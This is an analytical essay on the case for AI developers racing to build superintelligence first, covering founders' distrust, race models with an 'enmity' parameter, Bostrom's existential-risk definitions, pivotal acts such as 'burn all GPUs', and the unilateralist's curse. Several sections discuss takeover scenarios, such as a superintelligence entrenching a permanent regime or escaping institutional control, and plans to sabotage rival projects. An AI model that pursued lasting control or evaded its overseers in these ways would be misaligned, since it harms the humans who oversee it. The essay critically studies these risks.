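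A late entrant also does less harm than an early one. In the 2013 model, when nobody knows who is ahead, adding a third team can lower everyone's safety five times as much as adding a sixth. The defence is therefore weakest for OpenAI, which challenged one dominant lab, and stronger for companies that joined a crowded field.

### Who counts as trustworthy

OpenAI's founders were afraid of Demis Hassabis, then the head of DeepMind. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He also distrusted Google's co-founder Larry Page. Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital minds (Roytburg, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, 2026). Hassabis was more interested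 in curing diseases and scientific discovery, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026).

Within two years the founders had the same fear about Musk. They had agreed in 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise billions of dollars, and Musk wanted to be its chief executive and own most of it. On 20 September Ilya Sutskever wrote to him on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, warning that the plan could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". The two men shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

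Musk ended the talks nine minutes later. The week before, he had said that his initial control would "change quickly", and that he wanted a board of 12 to 16 people on which he would have about a quarter of the influence. OpenAI (2024) published this exchange to defend itself against his lawsuit, so the selection favours OpenAI. But in the same email, Sutskever and Brockman also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, and asked whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation".

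Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and its leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Altman testified that Musk had wanted his control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death, while Musk presented himself as the defender of the original mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Fortune, 2026), though he later supported Altman's return as chief executive. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said that some people might not want to "put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands" either. The jury rejected Musk's claims because he had filed them too late (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026), so it never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

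Critics of all these companies suspect that they talk about saving humanity to hide an ordinary wish for money and power. Brockman acknowledged in court that his stake in OpenAI may be worth more than $20 billion. Musk testified that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, and he now has his own for-profit AI company. The judge pointed out that it is in "the exact same space", according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Anthropic has just sold shares to the public. None of this proves that anyone is insincere. Someone who wanted to protect humanity from a bad developer and someone who wanted to get rich would both try to build the leading AI company, so outsiders can infer little about a person's motives from the attempt.

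Defenders of the argument can point out that some developers may be safer than others, even if all of them think well of themselves. The most useful evidence is what a company does against its own interests. Anthropic wanted to restrict the Pentagon's use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted it. Axios reports that rivals then accepted the "all lawful use" terms Anthropic had turned down. Anthropic's refusal is some evidence that the companies differ. The episode also shows that one company's scruples achieve little when others can supply the same product, which a defender could take as a reason to want the scrupulous company further ahead.

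Sutskever's email contains a better reply, which is to arrange things so that nobody has to trust the leader. It is easier for outsiders to check who can dismiss a chief executive than to check the executive's motives. But owners and directors can change a company's structure when it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI began as a nonprofit partly to avoid such conflicts, and last year it completed a conversion of its for-profit arm.

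Brockman suggested another safeguard in 2016. He wrote that many AI systems of about equal capability could keep any one bad actor in check, which would be a reason not to want a single leader. Amodei objects that AI companies use similar training and alignment techniques, which may all fail in the same way, so one company's systems could not be relied on to restrain another's. His objection also weakens the case for a careful leader, because extra care helps less if every company depends on the same flawed methods.

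### Anthropic and the "race to the top"

Anthropic grew out of distrust of OpenAI, which had itself grown out of distrust of Google. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that they "didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously", meaning the safety and consequences of powerful AI.

Anthropic calls its strategy a "race to the top". Amodei describes it as showing that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, so that companies begin to compete on safety. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him denying that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

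The influence is supposed to spread through hiring and sales. Amodei says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this, and that customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. His main example is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter security and safeguards as models become more dangerous. He says other companies adopted similar policies within a few months. Anthropic also paid for years of research into how models work internally and published it for others to use, although he says it had no commercial value at the time.

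These are Amodei's own accounts of his company's influence, and he has an obvious interest in how it is portrayed. It is also hard to know what rivals would have done without Anthropic. The mechanism is still plausible for precautions that recruits or customers can see and care about, but it is much weaker for those that outsiders never see, such as extra weeks spent testing a model that the company uses only internally.

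Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages other developers to adopt safety practices, but also encourages them to race towards superintelligence by building more powerful models. He thinks those safety practices are still "woefully inadequate", and adds that a company can set a good example from second place. A defender could answer that nobody copies a company that has fallen far behind, since researchers don't want to work there and customers don't want its products. That is a good reason to stay near the front, but a company can do that without being first.

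### Spending a lead on safety

The argument for coming first relies on the idea that a lead is a margin of safety. A developer six months ahead of an equally fast rival can stop for six months, or work at half speed for a year, before the rival catches up. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely read series of essays, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that having a lead of two years rather than two months could decide whether superintelligence goes well, and that two months would leave no margin for safety.

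Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show how alignment can fail, so he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a leading developer should stay ahead until models are close to those capabilities, then use its lead to slow down.

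A lead also has to last that long, and the leader may have to keep its discoveries secret to protect it. Sutskever recognized this in January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI launched with a promise to spread AI widely. He wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easier for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Secrecy may not be enough, however, because Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

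The leader must also be willing to slow down. In the 2013 model, the leader does slow down, but only as far as its lead allows. Real leaders may not slow down even that much, because a lead is also worth money and a company rarely knows exactly how far behind its rivals are.

Anthropic's delay of its first model is the best example of a company giving up a lead. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed releasing Claude by roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to be the one to "kick off a race". He believes the delay had real commercial consequences. If his account is right, companies sometimes choose caution despite competition. But the race began when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Anthropic's restraint postponed it by months at most. Anthropic was also a small company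 that had not yet sold a product. A company with public shareholders and tens of billions of dollars in revenue would give up much more by waiting.

The leading American companies are now so close that none can slow down much without falling behind another. America's lead over China is longer, but the companies could use it only by slowing down together, as Amodei proposed this autumn.

### A promise to help the leader

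A close rival could also give another developer a lead by withdrawing. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years. Like a merger, this would leave one fewer team in the race.

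The idea fits what Brockman had written to Musk in January. He argued that OpenAI should put more effort into safety because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He wanted OpenAI to communicate that it would rather lose than destroy the world in a close race. He described this outlook as "better red than dead", adapting a Cold War slogan for people who would rather live under communism than die in a nuclear war.

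Musk seems to have wanted something else. When he left OpenAI that February, he told staff at a meeting that he would pursue AGI at Tesla. According to Piedmont Exedra, OpenAI employee Joshua Achiam testified that he told Musk at the meeting that a race for AGI was an "unsafe proposition", and that Musk called him a "jackass". Musk denied calling anyone that, Lopatto (2026) reports. Amodei, who still worked at OpenAI, gave Achiam a trophy for standing up to Musk.

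The charter's promise is weaker than it looks. OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and the history of these companies suggests that their founders seldom see each other that way. The promise also doesn't cover the rivals OpenAI distrusts, which are the ones the argument for staying ahead is about. By the time a rival has a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years, OpenAI's investors may have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake in competing with it. The promise could still do some good, because employees could appeal to it if their leaders refused to stop.

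### Democracies and China

OpenAI's founders were already thinking about China in 2017. That July, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he warned. Brockman replied with a plan for OpenAI to start a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually become a government project.

Aschenbrenner made this argument most fully in his essay *The Free World Must Prevail*. He expected superintelligence to give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and feared that a dictator could use it to stay in power permanently. He argued that democracies therefore needed a healthy lead, to prevent this and to leave time for alignment.

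The argument is stronger between countries than between companies. Americans who prefer their own system of government don't have to rely on their leaders' good character, because voters can replace those leaders and courts can overrule them. But this protection depends on how well those institutions work, and a government with a superintelligence might be able to escape their control.

The Trump administration also wants America to lead, but Trump treats winning as the goal, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that America could slow down. Trump has insisted that "[w]e are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so", and his administration has promised to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers", as Rendall and colleagues report. A country that removes safety rules to gain a lead gives up safety now for a lead it may never use.

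Chinese officials reject the idea that countries should race. In July 2025, three days after the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI risked becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. His speech is weak evidence of China's intentions, because China is behind and is the target of American chip controls, so it has good reasons to oppose a race whether or not it is racing.

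Rendall and colleagues argue that an American race for superintelligence could provoke the Chinese effort it is meant to beat. They also point out that at most one side can win, and it might not be the United States. People who want America to stay ahead can reply that China might quickly decide to pursue superintelligence, and that it would then be too late to build a lead. Amodei was worried in 2025 when DeepSeek became the first Chinese company to match the engineering innovations of the leading American ones.

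He concludes from this that America should control chip exports rather than hurry. He calls the controls "quite essential" because a developer with more chips can train a better model however efficient training becomes. Controls can widen America's lead without any American company cutting its precautions, so they fit the safety argument better than a faster race at home does. They may still increase enmity, since a government that sees a rival deliberately holding it back has more reason to fear what that rival will do when it wins.

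## The case that a rival's success would be as bad as extinction

People who want to stay ahead of a rival usually think the rival's success would be worse than their own. Some fear it would be about as bad as human extinction. If they are right, almost any risk is worth taking to prevent it, including a high risk of causing a disaster themselves.

The full argument has six steps:

1. Whoever builds the first superintelligence gains lasting control over the world, provided they can control the system.
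2. The rival would either impose its own values on everyone or make a fatal mistake and lose control of the system.
3. Either way, humanity permanently loses most of what its future could have been worth.
4. The rival's success would therefore be an existential catastrophe.
5. If nothing else will prevent an existential catastrophe, people may do things they would normally forbid, such as attacking another country.
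6. They may therefore do such things to stop the rival.

When OpenAI's founders and Aschenbrenner worried about an AI-backed dictatorship, their reasoning roughly followed the first three steps. But the founders responded by starting a competing company, which is far from step 6.

### Why the definition covers more than extinction

Step 4 depends on what counts as an existential catastrophe. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the concept by sorting dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Bostrom calls a danger "terminal" if it kills its victims or cripples them for good, so a life sentence in prison can be terminal for one person, and permanent enslavement is terminal for a people. An existential risk is terminal for humanity as a whole. It would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

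A global dictatorship can therefore be an existential catastrophe even if it kills nobody, but only if it lasts. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as horrible but "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover. Past tyrannies have ended when the ruler died, the subjects revolted or a foreign army invaded. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and Bostrom suggests that advanced surveillance or mind control could protect it from revolt. If a superintelligence kept enforcing the founder's wishes, the regime might also survive the founder's death. Bostrom says that if a small group controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals, whether the result was a catastrophe would depend on the group's values.

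Alignment researchers commonly use "existential risk" in a broad sense that includes outcomes other than extinction. The *Existential risk* reference page on the Alignment Forum, a website where they publish their work, gives two examples, human extinction and permanent global totalitarianism.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argues that extinction is so bad mainly because of the future it prevents. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, that future would contain at least ten million billion lives. A regime that permanently wasted nearly all of that future's potential could destroy almost as much value as an asteroid that killed everyone, which is why Bostrom puts such different outcomes in one category. He calls the regime's outcome a "flawed realization", in which humanity develops extremely advanced technology in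 a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". This means that humanity achieves only a small part of the value it could have achieved, and nobody can feasibly put this right.

The definition also covers futures that few people would compare to extinction. One of Bostrom's examples contains vast numbers of very happy minds but lacks some other crucial ingredient of the best possible future. If a rival's victory led to this future, its inhabitants might think everything had gone wonderfully. Calling it an existential catastrophe would be correct under the definition, but listeners would probably imagine a tyranny.

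Some terrible futures, however, fall outside the definition. Bostrom regards even a delay of several million years as brief compared with what could follow. By that standard, a rival that dominated the world for a thousand years and then lost power wouldn't have caused an existential catastrophe, although about forty generations would have lived under its rule. To reach step 4, someone has to show that the rival's rule would never end, which is much harder than showing that it would be long and cruel.

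How much harder depends on details of the definition that philosophers still dispute. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define the term by a loss of potential or by a loss of expected value, the average value of possible futures weighted by their probability. Suppose a rival's dictatorship had a 5% chance of ever falling. Humanity would arguably keep its potential, since it could still recover, but the expected value of its future would drop sharply. The second definition therefore makes it easier to call a rival's victory an existential catastrophe, and whether the label applies then depends on how long the regime is forecast to survive.

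### How certain the first steps have to be

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the claim that a rival's success would be as bad as extinction means that enmity, e, is 1. Someone sure of the first three steps will have an enmity close to 1, but doubt about any of them can lower it a great deal.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone thinks a rival whose AI works as intended has a 50% chance of gaining lasting control, and that a rival with lasting control has a 50% chance of imposing values that waste 90% of what the future could be worth. In every other case, the rival's success would be as good as the team's own. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, so e is about 0.23. For someone who thinks both events are certain, e is 0.9. The two people agree about how bad the worst outcome would be, but only the second has a reason to treat the rival as an existential threat.

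The team's estimate of e should also depend on how much value its own victory would achieve. Bostrom warns that even if a completely reliable genie offered humanity any future it wanted, and everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a dismally flawed future without realizing it. Developers who win a race could make the same mistake. If the team's victory would achieve 30% of the possible value and the rival's 10%, the rival's success would be a third as good, so e would be about 0.67. A team that assumed its own victory would be perfect would put e at 0.9.

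The possibility of a fatal mistake in step 2 shouldn't affect e, because a rival that loses control of its AI hasn't succeeded. A team that doesn't estimate that danger separately will count it twice.

### When a team should race

Let d be the probability that a rival's project ends in disaster. A disaster is worth 0 and the rival's success is worth 1 − e, so the rival's victory is worth

(1 − d)(1 − e).

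Suppose the team will win if it races, and the rival will win if the team stands aside. The team should then race whenever its own chance of safe success is higher than this figure.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful rival has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a team's own AI has a 50% chance of being safe, so the team values its own victory at 0.5. If e is 0.2, it values the rival's victory at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it should stand aside. If e is 0.9, it values the rival's victory at 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so it should race, even though racing raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 50%. It should race even if its own AI had a 90% chance of causing a disaster, because 0.10 is still more than 0.09.

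This table gives the break-even point, the chance of safe success above which a team should race:

| | Rival's risk of disaster 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e = 0** | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| **e = 0.2** | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| **e = 0.5** | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| **e = 0.9** | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| **e = 1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At e = 1, a team considers its rival's success as bad as extinction, so it should race if it has any chance of succeeding safely, however careful the rival is. A higher e also gives the team less reason to help the rival reduce its risk. At e = 0.2, cutting a reckless rival's risk from 90% to 10% makes the rival's victory better by 0.64. At e = 0.9 the improvement is 0.08, and at e = 1 it is zero, so the team has no reason to share safety research with the rival.

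If e is above 1, the team would rather have a reckless rival than a careful one, because a disaster would at least stop the rival from succeeding. If e is 1.5, for example, a careful rival's victory is worth −0.45 and a reckless one's is worth −0.05. Values of e above 1 aren't absurd if the rival's world would contain enough suffering. In 2002, Bostrom described a world shaped by one selfish human mind that had been copied into a computer and made superintelligent, and he thought it could at worst be "worse than worthless".

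A team that races may still lose, and its entry may make the rival hurry. Suppose the team has an even chance of winning, and the race raises the rival's risk of disaster from 10% to 50%. At e = 0.2, racing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45, less than the 0.72 from standing aside. At e = 0.9, racing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.275, about three times the 0.09 from standing aside. People with very high enmity can therefore accept all the race models' findings on competition and danger and still want to race.

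They may also want to use force. Suppose a team is too far behind to win, but it could stop the rival with an attack and then finish its own project with a 50% chance of safe success. If the attack has probability r of starting a war that ends in disaster, attacking is worth 0.5 × (1 − r). At e = 0.9, this is better than letting the careful rival win as long as r is below 0.82. At e = 0.2, letting the rival win is better even if r is zero. The calculation ignores people killed in a war that humanity survives, which is a serious omission when deciding whether to attack.

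### From high stakes to the use of force

Bostrom defended a version of step 5 in 2002, using an example about nanotechnology. He imagined that a laboratory had developed a technology that would soon let "rogue nations" or even individuals destroy the biosphere, and that no defence would be ready in time. He hoped most countries would agree to regulate it, and argued that the others should face pressure to join, then force if persuasion failed. He thought preventing humanity's destruction would override the normal prohibition on violating a country's sovereignty. He added that the force should be no greater than necessary and that the attackers might owe compensation to the people of the country they attacked.

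This gives little support to step 6. In Bostrom's example, the technology is dangerous whoever has it, and failing to act would lead to catastrophe "with high probability". That is quite different from a country attacking a rival because it dislikes the rival's values, while building the same technology itself. Bostrom also wanted superintelligence to arrive early, because he thought it could help with other dangers, so he wasn't proposing to treat it like the nanotechnology in his example.

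Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb is easier to misuse. Under it, people acting for humanity as a whole should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. This divides all futures into two groups. Someone who puts a rival's success in the same group as extinction then has no reason under the rule to prefer it to extinction, even if a tenth of the future's value would survive, so an enmity of 0.9 is in effect treated as an enmity of 1.

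Bostrom calculates that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Taken literally, this could justify an attack that killed 50 million people if it lowered the risk by that amount. Bostrom doesn't draw that conclusion. He offers maxipok to help people decide where their altruism will do the most good, says it isn't absolutely valid, and acknowledges other moral ends. Anyone who wants to move from step 5 to step 6 has to explain why those limits don't apply to them.

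### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, also thinks someone has to stop careless AI projects, but he isn't mainly worried about their values. He and other alignment researchers call an action that could stop them a "pivotal act".

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, defines the term more broadly, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Researchers once used "pivotal" for catastrophes as well, but by late 2021 they used it only for events that secure a good outcome or make one much more likely. They keep the meaning narrow because people seeking funding can connect almost any project to the fate of the world. Curing cancer doesn't count, since the danger from AI would remain. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51% doesn't count either, though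 raising it from 10% to 90% would.

A pivotal act doesn't have to be an attack. In one of Arbital's examples, a limited AI copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, which would give them about 27 years to work on alignment for every day outside. Another possibility is to make some people much more intelligent than anyone alive today. In arguments about races, however, the term usually means a single action that stops all other projects from causing a disaster.

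Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that if the leading developers decided not to build dangerous AI, others would eventually build it, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the leader gaining that ability. Restraint by every powerful developer would only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. His assumption that rivals catch up quickly looks reasonable today, given how close the leading American companies are to one another.

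A careful developer could build a weak AI that was unlikely to hurt anyone. Yudkowsky compares this to building a sponge, which is very safe but does nothing to stop a careless competitor from destroying the world six months later. He thinks the careful developer therefore has to use its AI to change everyone else's situation.

He also denies that a weak AI could prevent every other project from building a dangerous system. Doing so takes a lot of power, so the AI couldn't be safe merely because it was weak. He points out that people have looked for a modest measure that would work and haven't found one. The developer would therefore have to align a system capable of killing everyone, and get it right the first time.

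Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this, and that it slightly overstates the power a real pivotal act would need. He uses it to test alignment proposals by asking whether they could keep such a powerful system safe. Critch (2022) objects in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that it would be safer for many institutions to share the work than for one laboratory to plan it alone. In reply, Yudkowsky wrote that he had chosen an alarming example because he wanted to be frank, and that other proposals sound less frightening only when they are vague.

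The argument is stronger against relying on any one modest measure than against combining many of them. Chip controls, inspections and agreements between companies might each leave gaps that the others partly cover. Yudkowsky would answer that a single gap is enough if one careless project can kill everyone. Whether one gap is enough depends on how quickly such a project could catch up and how dangerous its first powerful system would be.

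His main fear is clearly carelessness. His recurring example of a rival is Facebook AI Research, part of the company now called Meta, and he complains that the people leading some large developers "vocally disdain" talk of AGI safety. He judges success by whether people survive, not by whose values win. He would accept an AI that could carry out a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment".

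In the break-even calculation, this means d is close to 1. If a rival has a 99% chance of causing a disaster, its victory is worth only 0.01 even when e is zero. But Yudkowsky doesn't think his own side knows how to build a safe superintelligence either, so his side's chance of safe success is also close to zero and it has little to gain by racing. He would welcome a rival that had solved alignment, while someone with an enmity of 1 would see that rival as the greatest danger. People who want a pivotal act because they distrust a rival's values therefore can't rely on his argument.

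### Enforcing a worldwide ban

In 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause on AI development, Yudkowsky said that would be far too short. He proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of chips that train the most powerful models, limit the computing power anyone could use for training, and track every chip sold. They would lower the limit as algorithms improved. The proposal was an attempt to bring about the complete halt he had thought necessary in 2022.

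He also wanted states to be willing to enforce the ban with airstrikes on large clusters being built in countries outside the agreement, even at the risk of war. He wrote that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

Yudkowsky's proposal differs from a pivotal act because states would carry it out openly and without a powerful AI, under a rule that also applied to them. It resembles Bostrom's coalition against dangerous nanotechnology more than the six-step argument about a rival. He wanted the United States to show China that it wasn't seeking an advantage, and he called anyone who talked of arms races a fool. A state that bombed a foreign data centre while continuing its own large training runs would violate his proposal.

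Enforcing the ban is harder to justify than punishing a country for breaking a promise, because the ban would also apply to countries that never agreed to it. They would probably see an airstrike as an act of war, whatever reason the attackers gave. Yudkowsky answers that a superintelligence would kill people in every country, whether or not their governments had agreed to the ban. That is a strong reply if unrestricted development is very likely to end in extinction, as he believes. Someone who puts the chance at 1% may see nuclear war as the greater danger.

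## The case that treating rivals as existential threats is dangerous

Planning to prevent a rival's victory by force could be a mistake even if that victory would be a catastrophe. A team that prepares to stop its rivals gives them a reason to race. If several teams are able to attack, the one that does is likely to be the one that has most badly misjudged the situation. People also judge poorly when they stand to gain power. Public talk of a deadly race can also help start one.

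### Frightened rivals race harder

A rival can use the same argument for drastic action. If team A decides that team B's victory would be as bad as extinction and prepares to sabotage B, then B can reason the same way about A. B also has better evidence of a threat than A had, because A is planning an attack.

Fear of sabotage raises enmity between teams, which can make a race more dangerous before anyone attacks. "Racing to the Precipice," a 2013 paper, models enmity on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. When two teams don't know who is ahead, an increase in enmity from 0.5 to 1 can take them from full precautions to a 50% chance of disaster.

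Critch, an AI safety researcher, made a similar case in 2022 against developers who intend to use their own AI to shut down all other projects. The methods he had in mind were hacking into rivals' computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, flooding the media with campaigns to get them closed by law, or threatening them. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously favoured such a plan. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to.

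Critch thinks an organisation that intends to use force against its rivals does harm long before it acts. Other institutions won't want to work with an organisation that sees them as future targets. Its employees will leave and talk, so rivals will learn that it is willing to break into their property. Those rivals may fear for their physical safety, since a raid on a data centre can easily hurt the people inside. They also stand to lose any say over how to make AI safe, and all of this makes them more desperate to finish first.

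He expects trouble inside the organisation too. A large staff can't feel united against the world the way a handful of founders can. New employees will disagree with the official view, and their colleagues will start to wonder whether to trust them with the plan. The chief executive has particular reason to worry that someone who would break into another company for the greater good might also walk out with a copy of the AI, having a different idea of what the greater good requires. If the organisation builds a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it at once, before competitors can defend themselves.

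Critch accepts much of the reasoning behind this plan. He agrees that badly aligned AI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one of them will probably build it. But he thinks it is a mistake to assume that the first developer to succeed must deal with the others alone. Well before that point, the developer will probably have built systems with surprising abilities. It can show these abilities to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and those outsiders can help regulate everyone. He also accuses his opponents of weighing the consequences of the act while ignoring the consequences of planning it for years.

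The best-known reply draws a comparison with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses or bacteria more dangerous to study them. Governments had not banned this research, even though they had seen alarming demonstrations of it and had plenty of ideas for regulating it. Plagues are also easier to understand than misaligned AI, and much less money is at stake. Yudkowsky told Critch to get this research banned first, since that should be far easier. About a year later, the commenter who had raised the comparison partly retracted it, writing that governments still had not banned work on more capable AI but had moved closer to doing so than he expected.

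The same commenter objected that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with those of the alternative. If a team acting alone had a 10% chance of preventing extinction, and frightened rivals cut this to 5%, acting alone would still be better than relying on a treaty with a 1% chance of success. These figures are invented, but the commenter did think that acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to work.

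His estimate looks less convincing when we consider what would happen after the attack. Another participant pointed out that every government would then regard the team as an enemy, and that countries could rebuild their chip factories. To stop them from rebuilding, the team's AI would need to hold off the world's armed forces, and the team might have to govern the world. An AI that could safely do all that may be almost as hard to build as one that is safe in general, which removes much of the reason to prefer the plan.

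Some defenders also doubt that the plan makes rivals race harder, because rivals already have so many reasons to race. This is plausible for companies chasing hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, but less so for a government that shows little interest in superintelligence until it learns that a foreign laboratory intends to disable its computers.

### Fighting over whose values to use

Yudkowsky worried about the effect on rivals long before he wrote about pivotal acts. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, but only where those wishes agreed. One of his reasons was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's "initial dynamic", the procedure it would start from when working out what to do.

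Yudkowsky imagined members of al-Qaeda building the first superintelligence, with enough skill to control it and enough humility to fear their own mistakes. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew doing the same work. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice that he could accept and that would still rescue him from errors he doesn't know he is making. The best they can do is tell him to rely on what he and everyone else in the world would want if they were wiser. Yudkowsky concluded that he should take the advice he would give to them. He wrote that AI programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

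If rival teams all followed this advice, they might have little to fight about, since each would be building an AI that served the others too. Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether that was true. He had also considered a case in which only 20% of people care about fairness and the other 80% might agree to exclude them. A group that expected to be in the minority would still have a reason to want its own values to prevail.

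According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it, and one of its main problems is that human values may not converge. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, complained that the proposal amounted to ignoring the politics of AI design. In 2004 Yudkowsky regarded questions about terrorists as a distraction, because he thought well-meaning researchers were far more likely to destroy the world first. Hibbard's complaint has become more serious now that governments treat AI as a source of national power. They would want proof that a rival's system would serve them, and nobody knows how to provide that proof.

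People who expect a developer to impose its values if it wins the race to superintelligence have a strong motive to stop it. A team can weaken that motive by limiting what it would do with a victory. The motive is hardest to remove in people who think the future would be almost worthless unless the first superintelligence had exactly the right values. No two people have exactly the same values, so by that standard nearly every other developer is a threat, even if it is friendly.

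### The most mistaken team acts

Things can go wrong even if no team is hostile or afraid and every team wants only what is best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied groups in which any one member can act without the others' consent. If each member acts on its own judgement, the group acts too often, a problem they called the unilateralist's curse.

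The idea comes from auctions. Bidders for an oil field make different estimates of how much oil it holds, and the highest bidder has usually guessed too high. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that winners may have paid too much because everyone else at the auction thought the item was worth less. In the same way, the team that attacks a rival project may be the one that has most overestimated the benefits.

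Suppose that an attack would do more harm than good, and give it a true value of −1. Five teams could each carry it out. Each estimates its value with a random error that follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are independent. A team will think the attack is a good idea if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. Each team therefore has an 84% chance of correctly holding back. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84 multiplied by itself five times, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one attacks is

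1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.58.

No team in this example is biased or selfish, and each is right more than four times out of five. With ten teams, the chance of an attack is 82%. With five teams, the chance falls below 1% if the attack is much worse, with a value of −3. The curse is therefore most dangerous when an attack is a fairly bad idea that an intelligent person could mistake for a good one.

People can seldom measure the errors in real cases, but Bostrom and colleagues give an example from the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction, and vowed to tell no one. Other scientists may have made the same decision. When war broke out, Rotblat decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which triggered Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding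 that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim to know whether he was wrong to speak, but one scientist's decision to do so was enough to start the project.

### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. One way to do this is to share evidence and arguments before deciding. In the example, if the five teams averaged their estimates, their errors would mostly cancel out. This may be impractical when the teams are secretive or the evidence is dangerous to share.

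A team can also make allowances on its own. It should ask what the attack would be worth if every other team had considered it and decided against it, because its own decision matters only in that case. For initiatives that are as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a lone team should act if its estimate is above zero. With two teams, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. Four teams that followed this rule would carry out the attack in the example about 9% of the time, compared with about 50% if each trusted its first estimate.

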